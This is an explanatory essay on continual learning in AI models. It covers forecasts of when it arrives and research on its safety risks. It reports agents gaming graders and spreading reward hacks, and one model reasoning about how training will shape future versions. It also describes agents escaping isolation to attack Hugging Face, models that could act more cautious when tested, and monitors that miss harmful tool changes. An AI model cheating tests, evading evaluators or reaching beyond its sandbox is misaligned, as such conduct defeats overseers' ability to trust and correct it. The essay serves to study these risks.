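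In September 2026, Patel asked three AI researchers what technical obstacle would be the most likely reason if the world were not full of superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra imagined models that master everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but still struggle with real work. This could happen if models never learned to generalize their learning ability and nobody solved continual learning. He thought this unlikely because training by reward already produces some generalization.

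John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, agreed and added that models' weakest abilities hold back the rest. Models can write far more code than a person, but they don't make their users a hundred times more productive, because their judgement is still worse in places and they can't always check their own work. He also described a recurring cycle in which people greet a new model as AGI and find after a month or so that it feels dumb. This is partly what one would expect of a model that doesn't learn from use, although users also discover its existing faults over time. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thought much depends on how far today's transformers trained with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip.

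### Forecasting models with and without the gap

In *AI 2027*, continual learning develops gradually, so nobody has to solve the whole problem at once. The scenario's fictional company runs a new round of fine-tuning every week, and later every day, with more and more data from real work. Its approach is clumsy in early 2027 and more elegant by the middle of the year.

Extrapolating METR's measurements leaves the gap out. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. If this length $H$ doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months

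$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

An agent that starts at five hours needs five doublings to reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, this takes 35 months. At one doubling every four and a half months, which is closer to the rate since 2024, it takes less than two years.

The formula has no term for learning. Forecasting with it means assuming that developers will overcome any obstacle at the usual rate, whether by continual learning or by something else. It also measures the length of a task, not time in a job. An agent could complete a month-long programming project for a new customer and still be no better at serving that customer six months later. So the trend could continue for years and Patel still couldn't use it to predict when he can hire an AI editor.

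A forecaster who wants to include the gap can split the forecast in two. Let $n$ be the probability that human-level AI needs a new kind of lasting learning, $F_0$ the probability of human-level AI by some date if it does not, and $F_1$ the probability if it does. The overall probability is

$$P = (1 - n)F_0 + nF_1.$$

As an invented example, suppose that $F_0$ is 60% for 2030 and $F_1$ is only 30%, because someone would first have to invent the missing method. A forecaster who thinks the method is probably unnecessary, with $n$ at 20%, gets 54%, while one who thinks it is probably necessary, with $n$ at 80%, gets 36%. But if both expect automated research to find the method quickly and put $F_1$ at 55%, they get 59% and 56%. This shows why someone who co-wrote *AI 2027* could agree with much of Patel's essay and still expect change years earlier.

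### Would the change be sudden?

Samuel Knoche argued in early 2026 that there may be a continual learning overhang, meaning that the necessary methods already exist but AI companies have not yet made them work at scale. His main examples are Google's Hope and Titans, an earlier design from the same researchers.

Like the designs McDermott and colleagues favour, Titans has a small memory network that trains as the model reads. A surprising input, one that the memory predicts badly, causes a large update. In simplified form, with $M_t$ for the memory's weights and $S_t$ for the accumulated surprise,

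$$S_t = \eta\,S_{t-1} - \beta\,\nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha)\,M_{t-1} + S_t,$$

where $\ell$ is the memory's error on the input $x_t$, $\beta$ sets the size of the update, $\eta$ carries some of the surprise forward and $\alpha$ makes old memories fade. After fine-tuning for a test that scatters facts through long texts, Titans stayed above 90% accuracy at a million tokens, and Hope did so at ten million. But Titans had at most 760 million parameters, and the Hope models were small too.

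Knoche compares the possible effect of continual learning to that of reasoning models in late 2024, which many people credit with speeding up METR's trend. A model that stored memories of its work in its weights could avoid losing information through repeated summaries of a long task. He expects companies to start with updates that they compute once and share among many users, because serving separate weights for each user costs more. Large firms might then pay for their own versions, trained on their code and internal documents.

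Later results give his argument some support. Self-distillation works better in larger models, and researchers have trained a network to write adapters for a very large one. But neither result shows useful learning over months of work. One reader of Knoche's argument thought the real bottleneck was data. Books and PDFs rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving over a long period, so even a model with a suitable design might never learn to do this. If so, scaling up Titans would not be enough, and companies would first have to collect or simulate records of people learning this way.

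Patel argues that change could be sudden once AI can learn continually, because copies of one AI could work in every kind of job and combine what they learn. Ten thousand copies each working 40 hours a week would gain 400,000 hours of experience a week, about 200 years of full-time work. Patel thinks such a system might effectively become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms.

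This argument partly conflicts with Patel's reasons for valuing learning on the job. He emphasizes skills specific to one company, and knowing what his audience enjoys would hardly help a copy working in a hospital. The copies could still pool general lessons, such as how to interpret vague feedback, but someone would have to combine their updates without causing forgetting, and customers would have to allow it.

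Greenblatt adds that learning from few examples may take a lot of computation. He estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about $3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use $10^{27}$, or about 3,300 times as many. If AI matched the best human learners with the same amount of computation as the brain, he argues, companies would already have enough computing power to make it vastly superhuman. He therefore expects that AI, using far more data and computation than a person does, will automate AI research before it learns that efficiently.

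Patel doesn't expect the ability to appear suddenly. He thinks competition will push companies to release a broken early version first, which would give everyone plenty of warning. Such warning seems less certain than it did in 2025, since Anthropic's August and November results in mathematics both came from versions of Claude it had not released. But Cursor's frequent updates to its coding model already look like the clumsy early stage that both Patel and *AI 2027* describe.

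Gradual improvement in learning could still have sudden effects. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that work meeting 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so a firm can hand over a task only when the AI meets nearly all the requirements. If each task depends on different skills, firms will hand over tasks one at a time and the overall change will look smooth. If many jobs need the same missing ability, a modest improvement in it could let firms hand over many of those jobs at once. Patel expects something closer to this sudden change. Epoch's varied list of failures fits the smooth change better, because a better memory would not have corrected the low token limit or the preference for inferior work.

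### Three cases, and how to tell them apart

If human-level AI does not need weight-based continual learning, METR's trend and Amodei's guess are reasonable guides, and a forecaster can ignore the gap. In that case, a model with frozen weights that keeps notes should get steadily better over months in the same job, until it matches an experienced employee. Updating its weights should add little benefit beyond lower costs.

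If human-level AI needs continual learning and persistent memory, and a working method is near, forecasts based on frozen models will look too optimistic for a while and then too pessimistic. Giving a model notes would help for the first few weeks and then stop helping, while models that updated their weights would keep improving. The advantage of updating weights should persist or grow in larger models. Companies would probably sell lasting, customized versions, and customers would become reluctant to give up a model that had adapted to them over a year.

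If human-level AI needs a continual learning method that is still far off, AI may keep setting records in mathematics and programming while firms still hire people to supervise most other work. Notes would reach the same limit, and weight updates would either damage old abilities or stop helping too. Schulman's cycle of excitement and disappointment would continue. By Patel's 2025 reasoning, a delay past 2030 could easily last decades, though the latest results in mathematics make it harder to assume that AI won't help find the method.

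A poor score in an office does not by itself distinguish these cases, because the model may not be good enough at the work. Freelance projects are a useful comparison, since freelancers often start without knowing the client. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety describes in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures how often AI completes such projects at least as well as a paid professional did. The newest models automate substantially more of them than their predecessors. If AI came to do nearly all freelance projects well but still disappointed long-term employers, the likely reason would be that it doesn't learn on the job. If it failed at both, the cause would probably be something else.

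The most useful measurement would be how an AI worker's performance changes with time in the job, both with notes alone and with notes plus weight updates. Researchers would have to keep the same base model throughout, because a new release could raise the scores for unrelated reasons. Few firms would want to keep the same model for six months when a better one may arrive within weeks.

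## What learning after deployment means for safety

Frequent releases make it hard to study how an AI worker develops over months, but they help safety testers, who can examine each fixed model before the public uses it. Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that fixed weights had made alignment, the work of giving AI the right goals, easier so far. Millions of copies encounter millions of situations, but they are all the same agent. He expected continual learning to bring new alignment problems, and suggested that one way to keep AI safe might be to do without it.

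### Testing what people use

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a government testing body currently receives a model from the developer, tests it and writes a report. The developer then releases that same model, and the report stays valid until the next version comes out.

The Initiative contrasts this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. Six months later these findings may be out of date, even though nobody has attacked it. Security researchers have discussed software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, so it knows more about exploiting them. Users whose requests were refused often replied that they were security professionals,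 and most were. They were happier when CodeBot gave in, so it now refuses less. It may also have learned to recognize testers' formal, systematic questions and to be more careful when it sees them. If so, repeating the original tests would give reassuring results that don't reflect how it treats ordinary users.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, but the loss of refusals is easy to believe, because catastrophic forgetting can damage safety training too.

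Testing again after every update would be expensive. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates once a minute. That would make 720,000 new versions a day, and the tests that companies run before a major release cost too much to repeat nearly that often. Chan also warns that a model could adapt to tests it meets repeatedly. Testers can reduce that risk by testing a copy and then deleting it, but this doesn't lower the cost of testing.

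The Oxford Initiative limits the problem to changes to a model's weights and treats a product's memory as a separate matter. This seems too narrow, because testing an assistant with an empty memory does not show how it will behave after six months of use. Developers can fill the memory with invented entries before testing, but Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, doubt that this would be realistic enough, because real memories form over months and each affects what happens next.

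### How goals could change

Subramani and colleagues describe three ways a system's goals might change after release. In the simplest, nobody selects the training data. Before release, developers can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. A system that learns at work trains on whatever the job provides, and it becomes more like a system that scores well at that job. People change in similar ways. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. An AI clerk praised by its employer for cutting costs might learn to dispute correct invoices.

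A system might also change its goals by reasoning about them. A system meant to be both helpful and honest will face cases where it can't be both, and it may respond by ranking one above the other. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a larger step, value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians do this when they start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Such reasoning can lead someone to care about animals, or to conclude that killing everyone would be a good way to end suffering. A continual learner could keep these conclusions from one session to the next.

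One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. Subramani and colleagues reply that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, and that some developers want reflection on the larger ones. Anthropic, for instance, says in Claude's constitution that it hopes Claude will endorse its own values after careful thought. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several researchers disagree with them about what triggers value systematization. Their case also rests more on comparisons with human philosophers than on experiments.

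Goals could also spread from one copy of a system to another through shared memories or shared weight updates. Subramani and colleagues, drawing on the AI safety writer Alex Mallen, argue that a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to later copies, while a copy that only wants to finish its current task does not. Dangerous goals might therefore spread even if they were rare at first.

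### When training changes the weights

Fine-tuning experiments show that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were like this, compared with none of the original model's. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, so the model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the answers.

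*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes a similar result with a less artificial cause. Researchers let a model learn to cheat on its training tasks. Around the time its rate of successful cheating passed 2%, its results began to worsen on every misalignment test at once, including tests of deception and of willingness to take harmful actions as an agent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no misalignment on the same tests. The finding is relevant to any company that trains on results from real work. Cursor, for example, has already had to monitor its coding model for cheating.

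The changes in both experiments lasted, but researchers set up the training, so it only resembles learning on the job. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) came closer by studying models that produce their own training material. Some of these models set themselves coding tasks and learned from solving them. Although the material contained nothing explicitly harmful, every model became less safe, and in a longer training run the decline was gradual. Another model, which learned to operate a computer by practising tasks it had failed, stopped refusing some harmful requests and no longer avoided phishing websites. These systems learned from their own activity, but in practice environments and without customers.

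A model might also try to influence what training does to it. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also mentions evidence that models sometimes take later versions into account, and that some describe these as future versions of themselves.

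Apollo's finding concerns ordinary training, not learning after release. But a system that updated its weights every day would always be in training, so each day's work would give it another chance to reason this way.

### When agents gather memories

A system can become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues ran an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, through a standard set of software repairs three times and had it write down the strategies it learned. The agent's refusal rate for requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with those strategies in context. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

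Such a decline can be sudden. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent remained stable for 50 rounds of simulated conversations, then became much less safe by round 60. In between, the agent gave a refund to a customer who had no good claim to one, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with high ratings. The researchers measured its safety with only ten questions each time, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from their logs.

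Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, checked whether the memories themselves were to blame. Their agents gathered memories only from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests. Long prompts can confuse a model whatever they contain, so the researchers also tried replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web-browsing requests that succeeded:

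| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

This is probably because memories of harmless work record how to get things done, and rarely when to stop. But part of the increase comes from greater competence. In some cases the memories helped a model format its output correctly, so it could carry out a harmful request it would otherwise have failed to complete. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this accounted for 39% of the newly unsafe cases in a simulated household. When Zhao and colleagues also added memories of refusing harmful requests, the agents behaved more safely but refused more harmless requests too.

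*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite part of their own software (their standing instructions, memory or tools) with otherwise identical agents that could not. Each agent worked as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, and medical and financial records. The agents first did ordinary tasks and received feedback, which the first group could use to change themselves. The researchers then switched off further changes and gave both groups tasks that they could complete without breaking any safety rule.

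The agents that had changed themselves failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests, while their unchanged counterparts failed none. These figures exaggerate the difference because the researchers' software had searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the changed one would fail. Across every version of the tests that the search tried, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). Even this gap comes from a search for failures, so it doesn't show how often the agents would fail in normal use.

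The changed agents also completed more of the final tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%), so a firm would have a good reason to leave the feature on. One agent rewrote a tool so that it hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. This is convenient for people who need the details, but it can reveal them to a stranger who receives the next message.

The agents in these memory experiments retained what they learned in external memory, and the effects can continue as long as the memories or tools remain in use.

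### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how agents influence one another. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to report a problem it couldn't solve. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

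Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. When the record showed a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated too.

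The model's training makes a big difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when shown an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also helped, at least before the system had accepted a cheat. In networks of 256 agents that began with a single cheat, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds later if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings.

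All these models had fixed weights, and most of what they picked up did not last. Agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid's result is therefore mainly about learning in context and only loosely resembles continual learning. But a shared record can last. If a firm's code repository contains an accepted cheat, every new agent that reads it gets the same bad example.

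A group of AI agents at Google DeepMind working on mathematical proofs had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader, according to the website tbreak. The trick spread through the group's shared library, and the agents got through the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents checked the fake proofs, warned others or complained, but they had no way to stop it.

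In the most serious known case, agents taking part in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that bad behaviour spread among them. How strongly it spread is uncertain, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

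### Reading, deleting and copying what a system has learned

Memories stored as text are easier to oversee than those stored in a model's weights. If an AI clerk has written "dispute every invoice over £1,000" in its notes, a manager can find that line and delete it, and a filter can check each note before the system saves it. If the clerk has learned to do this through changes to its weights, nobody knows how to remove the habit reliably.

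Some developers remove dangerous knowledge from the training data before release. Weight changes also weaken this precaution, because a continual learner could pick up that knowledge later. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model can check the whole dataset first, but a malicious user could feed a continual learner harmful material one innocent-looking piece at a time. If the system stores what it learns as text rather than in its weights, a filter can examine everything it has kept.

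However, people can read a note and still miss the danger in it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each memory was harmless on its own and the damage came from what the memories had in common, so a filter that looked for harmful entries would have found nothing to remove. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if a system keeps the memories that improve its results, it will tend to lose those about safety, and later there may be no trace that a rule ever existed.

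Tools that an agent writes for itself are even harder to oversee. Das and colleagues built a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for risks the model has not dealt with. On one model, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures from changed instructions or memories but only 54.8% of those from tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the program.

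Text is also easier to copy than weights. Subramani and colleagues discuss how an agent might reproduce itself, without stealing any weights, by copying the files that define its personality and starting a new agent that reads them. They still worry more about shared memories that people can't read, since those could spread a goal without anyone noticing.

Whether AI systems learn through notes or through changes to their weights therefore matters for safety as well as capability. Subramani and colleagues find it plausible that readable notes will be enough to automate most white-collar jobs. In that case, they think it somewhat unlikely that companies will sell systems whose weights can change without limit. But the hardest research may need such systems, as Byrnes argues, and companies might then use them internally, where outsiders see less. Developers of open models might also release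 such systems publicly, which would put pressure on other developers.

### Testing whole trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that testers study how a system's behaviour changes as it learns, as well as how it behaves at release. Testers would let the system learn over many sessions in a sandbox, a controlled environment with simulated users and feedback. At intervals they would pause the learning and measure what the system can do and how it tends to behave. For example, an AI clerk could go through several simulated years at different firms, including some where people tried to corrupt it. The records would then be used to train a monitor that predicts how a system already in use will change.

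Two features of complex systems could defeat this plan. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow. Suppose that two clerks start a distance $d_0$ apart in their behaviour, that they then have identical experiences, and that the distance is multiplied by $g$ every week:

$$d_t = d_0\, g^t.$$

If $g$ is 1.5, the difference is more than 3,000 times as large after 20 weeks, and no monitor can predict that far ahead from imperfect measurements. If $g$ is 0.9, the difference shrinks to about an eighth of its original size. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend research on update rules that keep $g$ below one. Such a rule also makes the effects of any old experience fade, including the lessons a firm wants its clerk to remember, so it might make most sense to apply the rule only to behaviour that affects safety.

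The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns, some of which never appear in the sandbox. If one career in a hundred ends badly, a test of 50 independent simulated careers has a 61% chance of including no bad ones. At that rate, a company with a million AI clerks would have about 10,000 bad ones. A single unusual event could push a system into a bad pattern, as in the example of the customer-service agent and its refund.

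### Limits, logs and repeated training

The Oxford Initiative suggests limiting how far a deployed system may drift from the version that passed its tests, with new tests whenever it goes too far. One possible measure is the average KL divergence between the old answers and the new ones over $N$ test questions:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

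An average divergence can hide a dangerous change. Suppose a system goes from complying with one dangerous request 1% of the time to complying 99% of the time, while its answers to 9,999 other questions stay the same. The divergence on that request is about 4.5, but the average is only 0.00045. Learning to write in a firm's house style would raise the average much more. A useful limit would have to give extra weight to dangerous requests, but testers can do that only for the dangers they have thought of.

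The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what each system has learned since its release, which investigators could use to find when a fault began. A log can record every change to a system's notes in readable form. For changes to its weights, a log can show which conversations went into an update, but not what the model learned from them. The logs would also contain a lot of private information about customers.

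Another suggestion is to repeat part of the safety training. Subramani and colleagues imagine a system that gets a little character training, which teaches stable values and behavior, every day before it goes back to work. The little evidence available suggests this would help but not be enough. When Shao and colleagues gave a short course of safety training to a model that had become less safe through self-training, its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. They also told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions. It then refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but far below the original 99.4%. Both were quick, simple attempts, and daily training from the start might prevent damage that is hard to repair later.

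Some checks need so little computing power that they can run all the time. Chan mentions probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity for signs of trouble, and consistency tests that need no list of right answers. A consistency test might check that a self-driving car obeys the traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change, or that an AI clerk treats an expense claim the same way whether a director or a cleaner submits it. Chan notes that neither method has yet been tried on continual learners and that neither is sufficient alone.

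Chan also sees reason for hope, because keeping a system's values steady while it learns is itself a continual learning problem. A method that reliably protected old knowledge could also protect safety training, if developers could specify which values and habits should stay fixed.

### Faults that learning could correct

Continual learning could make AI safer in some respects. When a company finds that its model misbehaves in an unforeseen situation, it often adds a sentence to the model's instructions and waits for the next release. If the model could learn continually, the company could train the fault away at once, which might work more reliably than an added instruction. Subramani and colleagues caution that a method which teaches skills well may not teach good behaviour as well.

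Readable memories would also give overseers something new to inspect. One reader of their argument suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may be a better guide to its values than what it says, and harder to fake. An honest system that remembered its past actions in detail could explain them better than current models, which may have lost the reasoning behind an action by the time someone asks about it.

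One could also argue that worry about continual learning is misplaced because frozen models are dangerous enough. Vaid's agents learned to cheat from one another without changes to their weights, and there is no sign that the attack on Hugging Face depended on weight updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss a related objection, that testers already can't examine every agent that users might build around a released model. They accept that testing has to improve for frozen models too, and they see their proposal as part of that work.

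The objection is a good reason not to treat frozen weights as a guarantee of safety, but giving them up could make harm harder to investigate and correct. When a frozen model causes harm, investigators can run the same weights again, look for the fault and correct it in every copy at once. If a system has been learning for six months, the version that caused the harm may no longer exist unless somebody saved it, and a million other copies may each have changed differently.
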